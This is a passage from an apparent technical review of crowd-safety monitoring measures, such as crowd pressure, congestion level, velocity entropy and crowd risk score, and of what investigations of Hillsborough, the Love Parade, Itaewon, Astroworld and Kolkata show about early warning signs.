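Physics Today suggests that the ceremony may end safely because side streets can relieve the pressure when people are pushed towards the edge of the square. The entrance to the Love Parade had few ways out. Gu and Guiselin suggest that the ceremony ends safely because it is short and people know what to expect. None of these explanations has been tested, and a frequency spectrum contains no information about exits or how long people have been standing there.

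A rough calculation shows why a large orbit could be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. If 500 people of 70 kg each move towards a wall at 0.2 metres per second, their combined momentum is 7,000 newton-seconds. If they press against ten metres of wall and stop within one second, the average force is 7,000 newtons, or about 350 newtons for each half-metre of wall, roughly the width of one person. Volunteers in the tests quoted earlier tolerated more than that against a narrow bar. If the crowd stops in a quarter of a second, the force is four times as high, and any steady load from leaning adds to it.

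In comments for Science Media Centre Spain, Iñaki Echeverría Huarte, a physicist from Pamplona, calls the festival's motion "a benign version" of what happens in extreme danger. The description is fair if the oscillation shows that people have lost control of their own movement. The oscillation is a good reason to stop admitting more people and check the exits, but it is weak evidence that anyone is about to be hurt.

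### Crowd pressure in a crowd that came to no harm

The Pamplona data also allow a rough check of crowd pressure, which is density multiplied by velocity variance and reached 0.02/s² at Mina when turbulence began. Gu and colleagues do not calculate crowd pressure, but they graph mean squared velocity on a scale from 0 to 0.06 m²/s². Multiplying values on that scale by six people per square metre gives the following estimates.

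| Mean squared velocity (m²/s²) | Crowd pressure (1/s²) | Multiple of the Mina threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0033 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 0.18 | 9 |
| 0.06 | 0.36 | 18 |

The crowd's movement grew for half an hour, yet it would have had to remain in the lowest eighteenth of the scale to stay below the threshold. The size of the orbits also suggests that the crowd passed the threshold. At six people per square metre and one orbit every 18 seconds, crowd pressure exceeds 0.02/s² when the orbits are more than 33 centimetres across. Gu and colleagues report oscillations "over metres". Even orbits one metre across would give about 0.18/s², nine times the threshold.

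The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Helbing and colleagues smoothed velocities over more people than a 1.5-metre box contains, although this makes little difference to movement shared over ten metres. For their curve over time, they also subtracted the average velocity of the whole area, whereas the Pamplona figure includes movement shared by the whole crowd. In the best years, the velocity in a single box had an error of 0.05 metres per second in each direction, which alone could add 0.03/s² if the errors are random.

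Small values from Pamplona therefore mean little. But the crowd could have stayed below the threshold only if these differences accounted for almost all of the measured movement, which is unlikely when hundreds of people were visibly moving together. A crowd-pressure alarm set at 0.02/s² would probably have sounded in Pamplona every year. A higher threshold could prevent these false alarms, but it would have shortened the already short lead time at Mina.

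## Measures of conflicting and disordered movement

The people in the square at Pamplona were waiting, but in a station or at a festival entrance, people walk towards different places and get in each other's way, often long before the crowd is dense enough for a crush. Several research groups have proposed measures of this conflict, which a monitor could use to raise an alarm at densities that look harmless.

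### Why direction matters at equal density

Two people walking in the same direction at 1.2 metres per second get no closer to each other. The gap closes at 2.4 metres per second if they walk towards each other, and at up to 1.7 if their paths cross at a right angle. At the same density, people in crossing streams have to keep slowing down and stepping aside, while people in a one-way stream mostly just have to keep their distance from the person in front.

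At low density, such conflicts rarely hurt anyone directly, but they matter because they slow people's exit. *A universal function for capacity of bidirectional pedestrian streams* (Feliciani, Murakami and Nishinari, 2018) compares eight earlier studies. In one of them, a corridor could carry 2.2 people per metre of width per second when everyone walked the same way, but only 1.5 when half walked in each direction. At those rates, a passage five metres wide carries 660 people a minute one way and 450 both ways. If 550 people arrive every minute, the one-way passage can carry them all, but the crowd at the two-way passage grows by 100 people a minute.

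People in two-way streams tend to follow others going their way, which sorts the crowd into lanes. Stable lanes work almost like separate one-way streams, so two-way movement does not always perform so badly. In some studies of continuous streams, crowds split evenly between the two directions therefore did fairly well, and one study found the lowest capacity when only a tenth of the people walked against the rest. Counting how many people walk in each direction is not enough, because a useful measure has to distinguish orderly lanes from a mixture.

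### Congestion level and crowd danger

Feliciani and Nishinari, in *Investigation of pedestrian evacuation scenarios through congestion level and crowd danger*, measure disorder by the local rotation of the crowd's movement:

ω = ∂v_y/∂x − ∂v_x/∂y,

where v_x and v_y are the two components of velocity. A small wheel lying flat in the stream would turn if people passed it faster on one side than on the other, and ω expresses how fast.

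Their software divides the floor into cells 20 centimetres wide, averages the velocities in each cell over 2.5 seconds and calculates ω. It then compares the cells within a circle 1.4 metres across. The congestion level is

CL = (ω_max − ω_min) / v̄,

where v̄ is the average speed in the circle. Feliciani and Nishinari use the difference because rotation alone does not mean disorder. A dancing couple rotates strongly, but their movement is well organised. Dividing by speed raises the value when congestion slows people down. Crowd danger is the congestion level multiplied by density, CL × ρ.

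Suppose two streams pass each other, each at 1 metre per second, and the circle covers seven columns of cells. People in the first four columns walk north, and people in the other three walk south.

| Column, from west to east | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity northwards (m/s) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rotation ω (1/s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

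The rotation in each column is the velocity on its eastern side minus the velocity on its western side, divided by the 0.4 metres between them. In column 4, this gives (−1 − 1) / 0.4 = −5 per second. The largest value is 0 and the smallest is −5, so the congestion level is 5 per metre. At two people per square metre, crowd danger is 10 per cubic metre. If everyone walked north, congestion level and crowd danger would both be zero.

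Now suppose everyone walks south except a single file pushing north through column 4. The rotation is +5 on one side of the file and −5 on the other, so the congestion level doubles to 10 per metre. The measure therefore rises when broad lanes break up into narrow files, as it should.

When volunteers walked in all directions, the highest congestion levels approached about 15 per metre as density rose. Feliciani and Nishinari speculate that accidents become more likely when crowd danger exceeds 75/m³. At a congestion level of 15 per metre, this threshold is equivalent to a density limit of five people per square metre. In the two broad lanes above, crowd danger would reach 75/m³ only at a physically impossible density of 15 people per square metre.

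The measure provides information that density does not. Feliciani and Nishinari applied it to an experiment in which 273 young people competed to enter a mock concert. Density was high throughout the area, but crowd danger peaked in only two places, one near the right-hand entrance and one far from both entrances. The experiment cannot show whether people in those two places were at greater risk.

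Rotation also appears where there is no conflict. *mmFlux* (2025), which describes a radar system for mapping crowd flow, found strong rotation both at a sharp turn and along the border between opposing streams. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Avoidance in Pedestrian Merging in Controlled Experiments by Variance Indicator*, tried to separate turning from conflict in more than 300 experiments. In L-shaped corridors people only turned, while in T-shaped ones they also merged with another stream. Velocity variance reflected the change of direction, but the variance of speed alone captured the interference between people. For a camera above a corner, speed variance may therefore give fewer false alarms.

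### The congestion number

The congestion level is hard to interpret because it has units of 1/m and depends on the width of the cells. Zanlungo, Feliciani and colleagues (2023), in *A pure number to assess "congestion" in pedestrian crowds*, remove the units by comparing it with an extreme case. They imagine a whirl about the size of a person, with radius R, whose speed grows evenly from zero at the centre. Its rotation is three times its average speed divided by R. Two such whirls turning in opposite directions give a difference of

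ω_max − ω_min = 3v̄/R − (−3v̄/R) = 6v̄/R,

which corresponds to a congestion level of 6/R. The congestion number is the measured level divided by this extreme:

CN = CL × R / 6.

With R at 0.2 metres, the congestion number is 0.17 for the two broad lanes and 0.33 for the single file. Values far below 1 indicate smooth movement and values near 1 indicate extreme congestion, although values above 1 are possible.

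Zanlungo and colleagues tested the number where two three-metre-wide corridors crossed at a right angle. In one simulation, people marched in formation through the gaps in the other stream. In a second, they had no bodies and walked through each other, and in a third, they had solid bodies and tried to avoid collisions. The researchers also ran an experiment with 56 volunteers.

| People in the crossing | Highest density (per m²) | Highest congestion number |
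|---|---|---|
| Simulated, marching in formation | 8.8 | 0.26 |
| Simulated, without bodies | 9.5 | 0.37 |
| Simulated, with solid bodies | 8.8 | 1.26 |
| Volunteers | 2.7 | 0.45 |

The marchers and the people with solid bodies reached the same density, but their congestion numbers differed by a factor of almost five. A density monitor would have given the same reading for both crossings. However, the volunteers scored only slightly higher than simulated people who could not touch. Zanlungo and colleagues take this as a reminder not to judge a crowd by a single number.

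They also measured the congestion number for people walking in opposite directions round a ring. The density was constant and the speed barely changed, but the congestion number dropped suddenly when the crowd settled into two lanes. In another run, where groups kept drifting from the inside of the ring to the outside, it rose and fell with each conflict. At Shinjuku station in Tokyo, sensors tracked passengers for 18 hours. Average density was highest in the corridors, but the congestion number was highest, at about 0.35, where streams of passengers mixed.

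This makes the number useful for finding places where a station should separate its streams. Zanlungo and colleagues do not propose an alarm threshold, because nobody has yet established how the number relates to danger.

*Dimensionless Numbers Reveal Distinct Regimes* (Cordes, Schadschneider and Nicolas, 2023) also uses measures without units. Its Avoidance number measures how imminent collisions are, and its Intrusion number measures how far people enter each other's personal space. Together, they can distinguish a loose crowd on a collision course from a tightly packed one, which a single score might rate the same. The paper uses the numbers to classify crowds, not to predict accidents.

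### Velocity entropy

Entropy measures how evenly people are spread over a set of categories. To calculate it, software sorts their velocities into bins by speed and direction, finds the share p_i in each bin and adds up

S = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

Velocity entropy combines the entropy of people's directions with the entropy of their speeds. With eight directions, the direction entropy is 0 if everyone walks the same way, 0.69 if people split evenly between two opposite directions, and 2.08 if they spread evenly over all eight.

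Huang, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Congestion detection of pedestrians using the velocity entropy*, tested this measure on simulated crowds and on video of the Love Parade. Their software separated moving people from the background and estimated velocities from the movement of brightness patterns between frames (optical flow). It then detected congestion from sudden changes in the entropy, without tracking individuals. But Huang and colleagues tested it on a single disaster, and detecting congestion in that footage is easier than distinguishing a fatal crowd from other congested ones.

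Entropy also doesn't depend on where people are. Two orderly lanes and two streams pushing through each other have the same entropy if the same numbers of people walk in each direction at the same speeds. Smaller measurement areas reduce this problem because an area inside one lane contains only one direction of movement, but they also contain fewer people to fill the bins.

### The crowd risk score

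Nakayama and Onishi (2025), in *Quantifying Risk in Pedestrian Crowds Using Divergence*, argue that colliding streams matter more at low and medium density than disorder between neighbours. They start from divergence,

div v = ∂v_x/∂x + ∂v_y/∂y,

which is negative where people flow together and positive where they spread out. At Mina, convergence did not indicate the time or place of the accident, but that crowd was much denser than the ones Nakayama and Onishi have in mind.

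Instead of calculating the derivatives, they compare the people on either side of a point. F_x+ is the sum of the x-velocities of everyone to the right, with nearby people counting more, and F_x− is the same sum for everyone to the left. F_y+ and F_y− do the same for people above and below the point on the map. The crowd risk score is

CRS = −ρ [(F_x+ − F_x−) + (F_y+ − F_y−)].

The weights are the same Gaussian ones that other researchers use for density, with an R of 1 metre.

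The measures behave very differently from one another in idealised scenes. In each scene, the density is two people per square metre, moving people walk at 1 metre per second, and the measurement point lies on the boundary. Entropy counts only moving people.

| Scene | Congestion level (1/m) | Direction entropy | Crowd risk score (1/(m³·s)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way stream | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposing streams side by side | 5 | 0.69 | 0 |
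| Opposing streams meeting head-on | 0 | 0.69 | 4 |
| Stream reaching a stopped crowd | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Front of a group entering empty space | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The congestion level is zero in the head-on meeting because nothing rotates until people start to step aside. The crowd risk score is zero for the side-by-side lanes, which is reasonable if they are stable. But it also averages zero when two streams have mixed evenly, because the people on both sides of any point then move alike on average. In the last scene, the score gives a false warning because it counts people arriving from behind even when nobody is in front.

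Ashrafyan and Gomes (2026), in *Quantifying and minimizing collision intensity in stationary crowd flow*, propose a measure that responds to both kinds of conflict. It adds up, over all directions θ, how fast people approach each other:

C = (ρ²/π) ∫ max(0, −a(θ)) dθ,

where a(θ) is the rate at which people in that direction move apart, per metre of distance. A crowd turning like a rigid disc scores zero because nobody gets closer to anyone else. If the velocity changes equally sharply at the boundary, the head-on meeting scores about three times as high as the side-by-side lanes. Their paper is mathematical and does not test the measure on real crowds.

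### The fireworks-festival test

Nakayama and Onishi tested their score on video from a fixed camera at a fireworks festival. They adapted a head detector to the site with 11,504 labelled images, tracked each head and calculated its velocity over the previous second. They then cut moderately crowded scenes into five-second clips, each showing an area about eight metres on a side.

Two annotators independently labelled 417 clips "Danger" or "Safe". They received no explicit criteria, only several borderline scenes as references. Both chose "Danger" for 86 clips and "Safe" for 187. Nakayama and Onishi discarded the other 144, about a third. For a second test, the annotators judged which clip in each of 427 pairs looked more dangerous. They agreed on 345 pairs, and the test used only those.

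| Result (%) | Random ranking (calculated) | Density | Crowd danger | Crowd risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | about 32 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 93.7 |
| ROC-AUC | 50 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 96.1 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 50 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 80.0 |

Average precision is high when the clips labelled "Danger" come at the top of the ranking. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "Danger" clip scores higher than a randomly chosen "Safe" one. The new score did best on all three measures. Crowd danger did better than density at sorting single clips but worse on the pairs, which covered more varied scenes, so its advantage depends on the setting.

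These results are good, given that Nakayama and Onishi did not train the formula on the labels and the annotators did not know the idea behind it. But the discarded clips were presumably the hardest, and a monitor in use cannot skip them. The annotators labelled almost a third of the remaining clips "Danger", a far higher share than a camera would record on most evenings, so a larger proportion of alarms would be false in practice.

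More importantly, the test measures agreement with perceived danger. Nakayama and Onishi do not link any clip to an injury, and they propose using annotators with experience of crowded events in future. Annotators may be alarmed by colliding streams that sort themselves out within seconds, and may see no danger in a squeeze where people are silent. Ordinary pedestrians' perceptions can also differ from what density would suggest. Jia, Feliciani and colleagues report in *Evaluating the gap between the physical and psychological congestion of pedestrian flow* that people in earlier field experiments walked slowly even in uncrowded areas to avoid possible collisions ahead. Density's poor result therefore shows that it is a bad predictor of the annotators' impressions, but does not establish how well it predicts injuries.

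A five-minute recording of a 13-by-13-metre area shows how the score could help an operator. When a traffic light turned red, waiting people narrowed a two-way pavement, others entering from the side ran into both streams, and the score peaked. Then people formed lanes and gave way to each other, and the score fell although about as many people were still there. It rose again when another group entered and dropped once the light turned green. The score could have shown a steward when to hold back the people at the side for a minute, whereas the head count gave little indication.

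### Still crowds and near-zero speeds

These measures are most useful in places like that pavement, where people can still choose their path and staff can separate the streams. They become unreliable as the crowd stops moving.

Nakayama and Onishi treat smooth or stationary crowds as generally safe, and their score is zero when nobody moves. For two streams meeting head-on at speed v, the score is ρ²v, which is 4 at two people per square metre and 1 metre per second. If six people per square metre are slowly squeezed together from both sides at 2 centimetres per second, the score is only 0.72, even though they may be struggling to breathe. They also note that the same local risk can be better or worse depending on whether people have space to escape, which the score does not include.

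The congestion level has the opposite problem because it divides by speed. If everyone in the two broad lanes slows from 1 metre per second to 10 centimetres per second, the rotation and the average speed both fall by a factor of ten, so the congestion level remains 5. This is useful when conflict has slowed a crowd to a shuffle. But in a motionless crowd, the software divides one tracking error by another. If the velocity in every cell is random noise, a rough calculation gives a congestion level of about 15 per metre, however small the noise. Crowd danger would then pass 75/m³ in any standing audience with more than about five people per square metre, whether or not people were being crushed.

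Many cells would have no velocity measurement. A square metre contains 25 cells, and the heads of six people standing still occupy about six of them. Calculating rotation requires values in the surrounding cells, so the software may find no rotation only because it has too few measurements.

If designers ignore the congestion level below a minimum speed, they might miss a real warning. Zanlungo, Feliciani and colleagues (2020), in *Some considerations on crowd Congestion Level*, point out that strong rotation inside a packed, almost motionless crowd could signal great danger. To detect this rotation, a monitor would have to measure movements of a few centimetres per second more accurately than the tracking noise allows, or average them over longer periods.

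## What disaster investigations found about warning signs

Researchers have tested most crowd measures on volunteers, simulations and festivals where nobody died. Disaster investigations cover fatal crowds, but their evidence is seldom in the form a designer would want. Official investigators counted heads on photographs of the fatal crush at Hillsborough in 1989, and calculated density and force for Itaewon afterwards. The evidence from the Love Parade, Astroworld and Kolkata consists mainly of video and testimony.

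### Hillsborough: a counter that could not see the pens

On 15 April 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football ground in Sheffield, England, killed 97 Liverpool supporters at a cup semi-final. They were standing on a terrace divided by fences into pens. The obvious way in from the turnstiles was a 23-metre tunnel that led down into pens 3 and 4, behind the goal. Each of these pens had one narrow gate in its front fence. The pens at the sides still had plenty of room.

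Hillsborough already had an automated crowd monitor. Taylor (1989), the judge who led the public inquiry, describes it in *Hillsborough Taylor Interim Report 1989*. A computer counted people through the turnstiles and flashed a warning when a section came within 15 per cent of its capacity. The capacity of the west terraces was 10,100, so the warning would have come at 8,585. The computer could not measure how many people were in each pen.

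The turnstile system's final count for the day was 7,038. One turnstile was undercounting, and about 2,200 people came in through an exit gate without passing a turnstile. On these figures, the warning would never have appeared, even though people were dying in the central pens.

Engineers from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, later worked out how full pen 3 had been. Nicholson (1989), in *The Hillsborough Incident 15 April 1989*, explains that the engineers marked each visible head on photographs taken at 15:03. They then photographed the empty pens from the same position to locate the pens' boundaries and barriers.

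| Part of pen 3 | Area (m²) | People | People per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back | 35.9 | 268 | 7.5 |
| Upper middle | 50.2 | 382 | 7.6 |
| Lower middle | 50.2 | 409 | 8.1 |
| Front | 51.7 | 517 (assumed) | 10.0 (assumed) |
| Whole pen | 188.0 | 1,576 | 8.4 |

The figure for the front, where the crush was worst, is the least reliable. People outside the pen hid many of those inside, so Nicholson assumed a density of ten per square metre to estimate the number there, which was a third of the estimated total of 1,576. Volunteers in HSE's laboratory had reached that density without undue discomfort, and a count in part of the front area on another photograph supported it.

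At the time, the Green Guide allowed at most 5.4 people per square metre, or 1,015 people in pen 3. Nicholson calculated that shortcomings in the barriers and layout should have reduced this limit to 822, or about 4.4 per square metre, but the pen held nearly twice that many people.

The limit for the terrace as a whole was also too high. According to the Independent Office for Police Conduct's *The safety of Hillsborough Stadium*, the safety certificate allowed 7,200 people on the main part of the terrace. An engineer who advised the later inquests put the proper limit at 4,518 at most, and possibly as low as 3,089. A monitor that counted perfectly but used the certificate's limit would still have raised the alarm too late.

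### How long before the deaths was the danger visible?

The photographs from 15:03 show the crush already happening, so they cannot show how early a density alarm would have sounded. Witnesses and video provide some evidence about the period before then. IOPC's *2.40pm–3.15pm* describes the central pens as full, or very close to full, by about 14:40.

| Time | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About 14:40 | Pens 3 and 4 full or nearly full | IOPC |
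| 14:47 | An officer outside asks permission to open the exit gates | Taylor |
| By 14:50 | Pens 3 and 4 clearly above 5.4 people per m² | Taylor |
| 14:52 | Exit gate C opens | Taylor |
| About 14:55 | The crush suddenly becomes much worse | IOPC |
| 14:55:57 | Video shows people climbing the fences | IOPC |
| 14:57 | The gate at the front of pen 3 bursts open | IOPC |
| 15:04 | A surge probably breaks a barrier in pen 3 | Taylor |
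| 15:05 | The referee stops the match | Taylor |

A local density alarm set at 5.4 people per square metre would have sounded by 14:50, at least five minutes before the crush intensified. If the pens passed that density at 14:40, the alarm would have given about 15 minutes' warning.

How useful a lead time is depends on how quickly staff can stop more people from arriving. Five minutes' warning would hardly have been enough to relieve the crowd at Mina, but it could have been at Hillsborough. Taylor writes that a few officers could have closed the tunnel and sent people to the side pens, as the police had done at the semi-final the year before.

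### The gate that relieved one crush and fed another

The police opened gate C because of a separate crush outside the ground. Seven turnstiles had to admit all 10,100 people with tickets for the terraces. More than 5,000 people had gathered in and around the approach by 14:45, and the crush slowed the turnstiles further. Superintendent Marshall, who was in the crowd, warned the control room that someone would be killed if the gates stayed shut.

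Nicholson estimates that about 2,000 people came through gate C in five and a half minutes, or roughly 360 a minute. Until then the seven turnstiles together had admitted about 77 a minute. Pens 3 and 4 covered 380 square metres, so every 380 people who entered them raised the average density by one person per square metre. If only half of the 2,000 had walked down the tunnel, the density would have risen by 2.6 people per square metre.

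Taylor thinks the police were right to open the gate at that stage, because they had already lost control outside. He calls the failure to close the tunnel a "blunder of the first magnitude". The IOPC's *Re-examining the opening of the exit gates* notes that the central pens were already full or nearly full, and that nobody stopped more people from going in.

At Hillsborough, a density monitor above the turnstiles would have raised a correct alarm before 14:52. It would then have shown density falling, and an operator watching only that monitor would have concluded that the danger was over. A counter at the mouth of the tunnel would have shown within seconds that it was not. The flow into the pens was the clearest warning of the final, fatal increase in crowding, and the density in the pens showed why they could not hold more people.

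### Surges that did not recede

Movement would have been harder to interpret. Terrace crowds regularly surged forward and swayed back, and many supporters enjoyed it. An alarm based on velocity variance or rhythmic movement might therefore have sounded at many harmless matches.

On the day, the crowd stopped swaying back. Inspector Bullas, watching from the stand above, told investigators that a wedge of people came out of the tunnel, moved down the terrace and stayed there. Taylor says that in the surges generally, the weight of numbers kept the pressure on. A monitor that measured how violently people moved would have registered each surge, but its reading could have dropped once everyone was wedged in place. To identify the danger, software would have had to detect that people moved forwards and did not return.

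Nobody calculated velocity variance or a frequency spectrum for the pens, so these are inferences from what witnesses saw.

### What the broken barrier says about force

No instrument recorded the force on the crowd. The best physical evidence is crush barrier 124A in pen 3, where two spans twisted and broke. Barriers of this kind had to withstand 6,000 newtons per metre in three five-minute tests. This one had passed in July 1988, although a stricter reading of an ambiguous rule would have required another test.

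HSE's tests suggested that the barrier, though badly corroded, could probably still have carried the test load of 6,000 newtons per metre. If so, the crowd pushed harder than that. Spread evenly, the test load puts 3,000 newtons on each half-metre of barrier, which is roughly one person's width. This exceeds the 2,550 newtons at which the rib-cage model of Kroll and colleagues predicts flail chest. However, the load on a barrier does not necessarily all fall on people's chests, since several barriers were too low and people bent over them under the pressure.

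The investigations disagree about when and why barrier 124A collapsed. Taylor thinks the surge at 15:04 probably caused the collapse, whereas the IOPC places it shortly after the influx from gate C. Taylor also thinks the earlier removal of another barrier, number 144, contributed by leaving an open path from the tunnel, but the IOPC's *Changes to the barrier layout* finds no evidence of a direct effect. *Information relating to the Hillsborough Stadium incident 15 April 1989* (2012) lists HSE's separate calculation of the load needed to break barrier 124A, but a calculation made afterwards cannot show how the load rose.

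A load sensor on the barrier could have shown that rise. But it would have detected only part of the danger, since people also died in pen 4, where no barrier broke.

### Why the control room did not react

The police control room at Hillsborough overlooked the pens and had five cameras with zoom lenses. The Hillsborough Independent Panel's *Hillsborough Report 2012* (2012) confirms that the cameras showed people in distress. The officers in charge noticed nothing wrong until people spilled out beside the pitch. They assumed that supporters were invading it and called for reinforcements and dog handlers.

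Part of the reason was that the officers' written orders dealt with disorder and did not tell those beside the pitch to watch for overcrowding. The view was also deceptive. A superintendent walking towards the pens did not think they were overcrowded until he was very close, and people at the back of the same pens were still watching the football.

The officers also had a poor idea of what "full" meant. The match commander, Duckenfield, thought a pen was full when people stood "shoulder to shoulder and chest to back". Taylor tested several densities in a laboratory and found that 5.4 people per square metre left considerably more room than that. A number on a screen might have corrected this misjudgement if somebody had set the limit properly and given the officers a reason to watch the number.

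### The Love Parade: falls that a camera may miss

On 24 July 2010, 21 people died in a crush at the Love Parade in Duisburg, on a ramp that served as both entrance and exit. Police cordons held people back for part of the afternoon. After the cordons broke up, arriving and departing visitors packed together on the ramp.

Helbing and Mukerji reconstructed the events from public material, including YouTube videos, reports by the media and authorities, satellite maps and 360-degree photographs, according to EPJ Data Science's *Countering crowd control collapse*. They concluded that the police could not control the forces in the crowd from outside. Their analysis was qualitative, and they inferred the forces from how the crowd moved because nobody had measured them.

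Gu and colleagues found slow orbits and a density of about eight people per square metre in clips too short to show when the danger began.

Eyewitnesses noticed things that the cameras did not record well. Chatagnon and colleagues cite Sieben and co-workers' analysis of witness statements, which contains 32 references to falling, though several people may have described the same fall. Witnesses also often mentioned trouble with their legs and feet. These accounts suggest that many of the critical events happened below the heads that overhead software tracks.

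Density readings could even be misleading, because a head detector stops counting people who fall and are covered by others. If ten of 80 people on ten square metres go down, the measured density may drop from eight to seven people per square metre just as a crowd collapse begins. A monitor that looked for sudden gaps among the heads might detect this, but only after the first fall.

The criminal case did not produce an agreed timetable of warning signs. In 2016 the regional court in Duisburg refused to open a trial, largely because it considered an expert report by Keith Still unusable. A higher court overturned this decision, and the trial began in 2017. The new expert, traffic engineer Jürgen Gerlach, attributed the disaster to a combination of failures in planning and in steering the crowd on the day. The court ended the trial in May 2020 without a verdict.

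Comparing expected arrivals with the ramp's capacity could have given the earliest warning, since planners can do this before anyone arrives. On the day, flow in both directions probably rose to a dangerous level before density did, although no published count shows whether it did.

### Itaewon: calculated densities and early calls

On 29 October 2022, a crush in a narrow, sloping alley in the Itaewon district of Seoul killed 159 people. The South Korean police published the results of a special investigation in January 2023. The country's National Forensic Service had estimated how crowd density in the alley changed during the first ten minutes of the crush.

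| Time | Estimated people per m² |
|---|---|
| 22:15 | 7.7–8.4 |
| 22:20 | 8.1–9.4 |
| 22:25 | 9.1–10.7 |

The forensic experts also calculated that victims bore an average force of about 2,200 to 5,500 newtons. The wide range shows how uncertain such a calculation is, but even the lower figure is about twice the load that Hopkins and colleagues associated with death after four to six minutes.

The density estimates begin at 22:15, when people started to fall. A local density alarm set at six or seven people per square metre would have sounded by then, but the estimates do not show how much earlier. The steady rise in density after 22:15 matters for rescue because people were still arriving from above while others lay trapped below.

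Emergency calls are better evidence of the lead time. Eleven people called the police about the crowd before the first falls. The first caller, at 18:34, complained that people could not get down the alley because others kept pushing up it, and feared that someone would be crushed to death. The crush came three hours and 41 minutes later. A measure of conflict between opposing streams might have detected the problem at about the time of that call. But two-way movement is common in a nightlife district, so such a measure could also have raised false alarms on many weekends.

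### Astroworld: warnings from staff and a slow squeeze

Ten people died of compressive asphyxia after a crush at the Astroworld festival in Houston, Texas, on 5 November 2021. Houston police said that people in one part of the audience were slowly compacted until the crowd collapsed. They ruled out a stampede and a sudden surge towards the stage. People had moved into that section from the side, and barriers left them few ways out.

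The organisers had limited attendance to 50,000. Like the turnstile counter at Hillsborough, this limit applied to the whole site and did not prevent people from packing into one section. An alarm based on velocity variance could easily have missed such a slow squeeze. Local density is the most plausible early signal in the police account, but the account does not include the density readings over time needed to calculate a lead time.

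Staff recognised the danger around the start of the main performance, shortly after 21:00. One festival worker warned by text that people were coming over the barrier unconscious and that somebody would end up dead. Officials declared a mass-casualty incident at 21:38, but the performance continued for about another half hour. Audience members also shouted for help and tried to alert camera operators.

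The worker's warning was already specific, and a monitor might have backed it up with a number. But the people with the power to stop the show did not act on the warning in time, and a better target quantity would not have solved that problem.

### Kolkata: what investigators have established so far

The crush in Kolkata on 17 October 2026 killed 19 people at a pandal, a temporary pavilion for the Durga Puja festival. *Rain, crowd surge led to fatal Kolkata pandal stampede* (Waje, 2026) reports preliminary police findings that it began around 19:30, when sudden rain led to a surge near the exit gate. Some visitors did not want to go out and stayed near the gate, the crowd grew, and people stumbled over one another. Daily Pioneer's *Chorbagan stampede* (2026) adds that the first person fell about 11 feet (3.4 metres) from the gate.

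A loudspeaker announcement also told visitors to leave because the pandal was collapsing. Police arrested two people for allegedly making a false announcement. IANS's *Kolkata Durga Puja stampede* (2026), an 11 November account of the police investigation, reports that the announcement set off a panicked rush to the exit. The preliminary findings from October attribute the stumbling to jostling as the crowd grew. Both accounts can be true. If the first fall came before the announcement, overcrowding alone was enough to cause it. If it came afterwards, a monitor could have shown that the crowd was vulnerable but not what would trigger the fall.

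The autopsies are consistent with either sequence. Sam (2026), in *Kolkata Durga Puja Stampede*, reports preliminary findings that most victims died of traumatic asphyxia from chest compression, and that several had broken ribs, damaged lungs or ruptured organs. The victims Gill and Landi reviewed had no fractures, so the broken ribs may indicate higher loads, perhaps in a pile of people. The final reports were not yet available.

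Some early details remain doubtful. A photo caption in Hindustan Times' *'Swelling crowd, situation worsened by rain'* (2026) says the exit gate collapsed under the pressure of the crowd, but the later police accounts do not mention this. Newspapers also differ on how many of the dead were women and children.

A separate judicial commission started work on 22 October and has three months to report. Its head, a retired judge, called the entrance and exit "pathetically narrow" in IANS's *Entry and exit routes were pathetically narrow* (2026) and said the emergency exit had been closed. The judge added that it was too early to draw conclusions.

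Nobody has published a density, flow or force for the pandal. A police source told IANS that the number of visitors was well above capacity but gave no figure. Video described by Stephen N R shows dozens of people trapped shoulder to shoulder in a covered passage, some holding on to the walls to stay upright. It does not show how long they had been there.

If the police account is right, counters at the entrance and exit might have given the first warning, since the rain slowed departures while increasing arrivals. It is less certain that anyone could have used the warning. The police told IANS that most of the guards had no experience with festival crowds and that no experienced officer supervised them. Investigators are also checking whether reports of congestion reached the authorities in time.

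### Calls for help as an alarm

People inside a crowd can feel forces that no camera can measure, which makes their reports valuable. Their warnings came at very different stages:

- **Hillsborough:** at 14:59, officers at police headquarters heard sounds of distress over the radio and asked whether the ground needed ambulances. The control room answered that it had no reports of injuries. The request for a fleet of ambulances followed about seven minutes later.
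- **Itaewon:** the first caller warned the police more than three and a half hours before people began to fall.
- **Astroworld:** staff warned of deaths when people were already losing consciousness.

A system could use the number of calls as its target quantity. In Itaewon, calls came in at 20:53, 21:00 and 21:02. An alarm that required three calls about the same street within 15 minutes would have sounded at 21:02, 73 minutes before the first falls. But this rule is based on the same calls that would be used to judge it. Estimating how often it would sound on busy evenings requires comparing it with calls about crowds that dispersed safely.

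Falling call numbers are also poor evidence that the danger has eased. Nobody called the police about the Itaewon crowd for 41 minutes after 21:10, and the crush happened later. People with trapped arms cannot reach their phones, and others may stop calling because they expect someone else to call.

Sound is ambiguous too. Supporters at Hillsborough were singing and shouting, and officers close to the fence at first took the screams for ordinary noise. One constable recalled noticing "a different type of scream" only after the gate had burst open for the second time. A system using microphones might detect such a change, but at a concert it would have to separate it from music and cheering. A person's description of being unable to move or breathe is much stronger evidence of danger than loudness.

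### The quantities compared

"Not known" in this table means that the findings described above contain no measurement or calculated value.

| Case | Density (people per m²) | Flow | Velocity variance or oscillation | Contact force | Lead time of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillsborough | 7.5–8.1 from headcounts; 10 assumed at the front | About 360 a minute through gate C | Not known | Not known; a barrier tested at 6,000 N per metre broke | At least 5 minutes from local density |
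| Love Parade | About 8, from one video frame | Not known | Orbits in two clips; variance not known | Not known | Not known |
| Itaewon | 7.7–10.7, estimated afterwards | Not known | Not known | 2,200–5,500 N, calculated afterwards | 3 hours 41 minutes from the first call |
| Astroworld | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Kolkata | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

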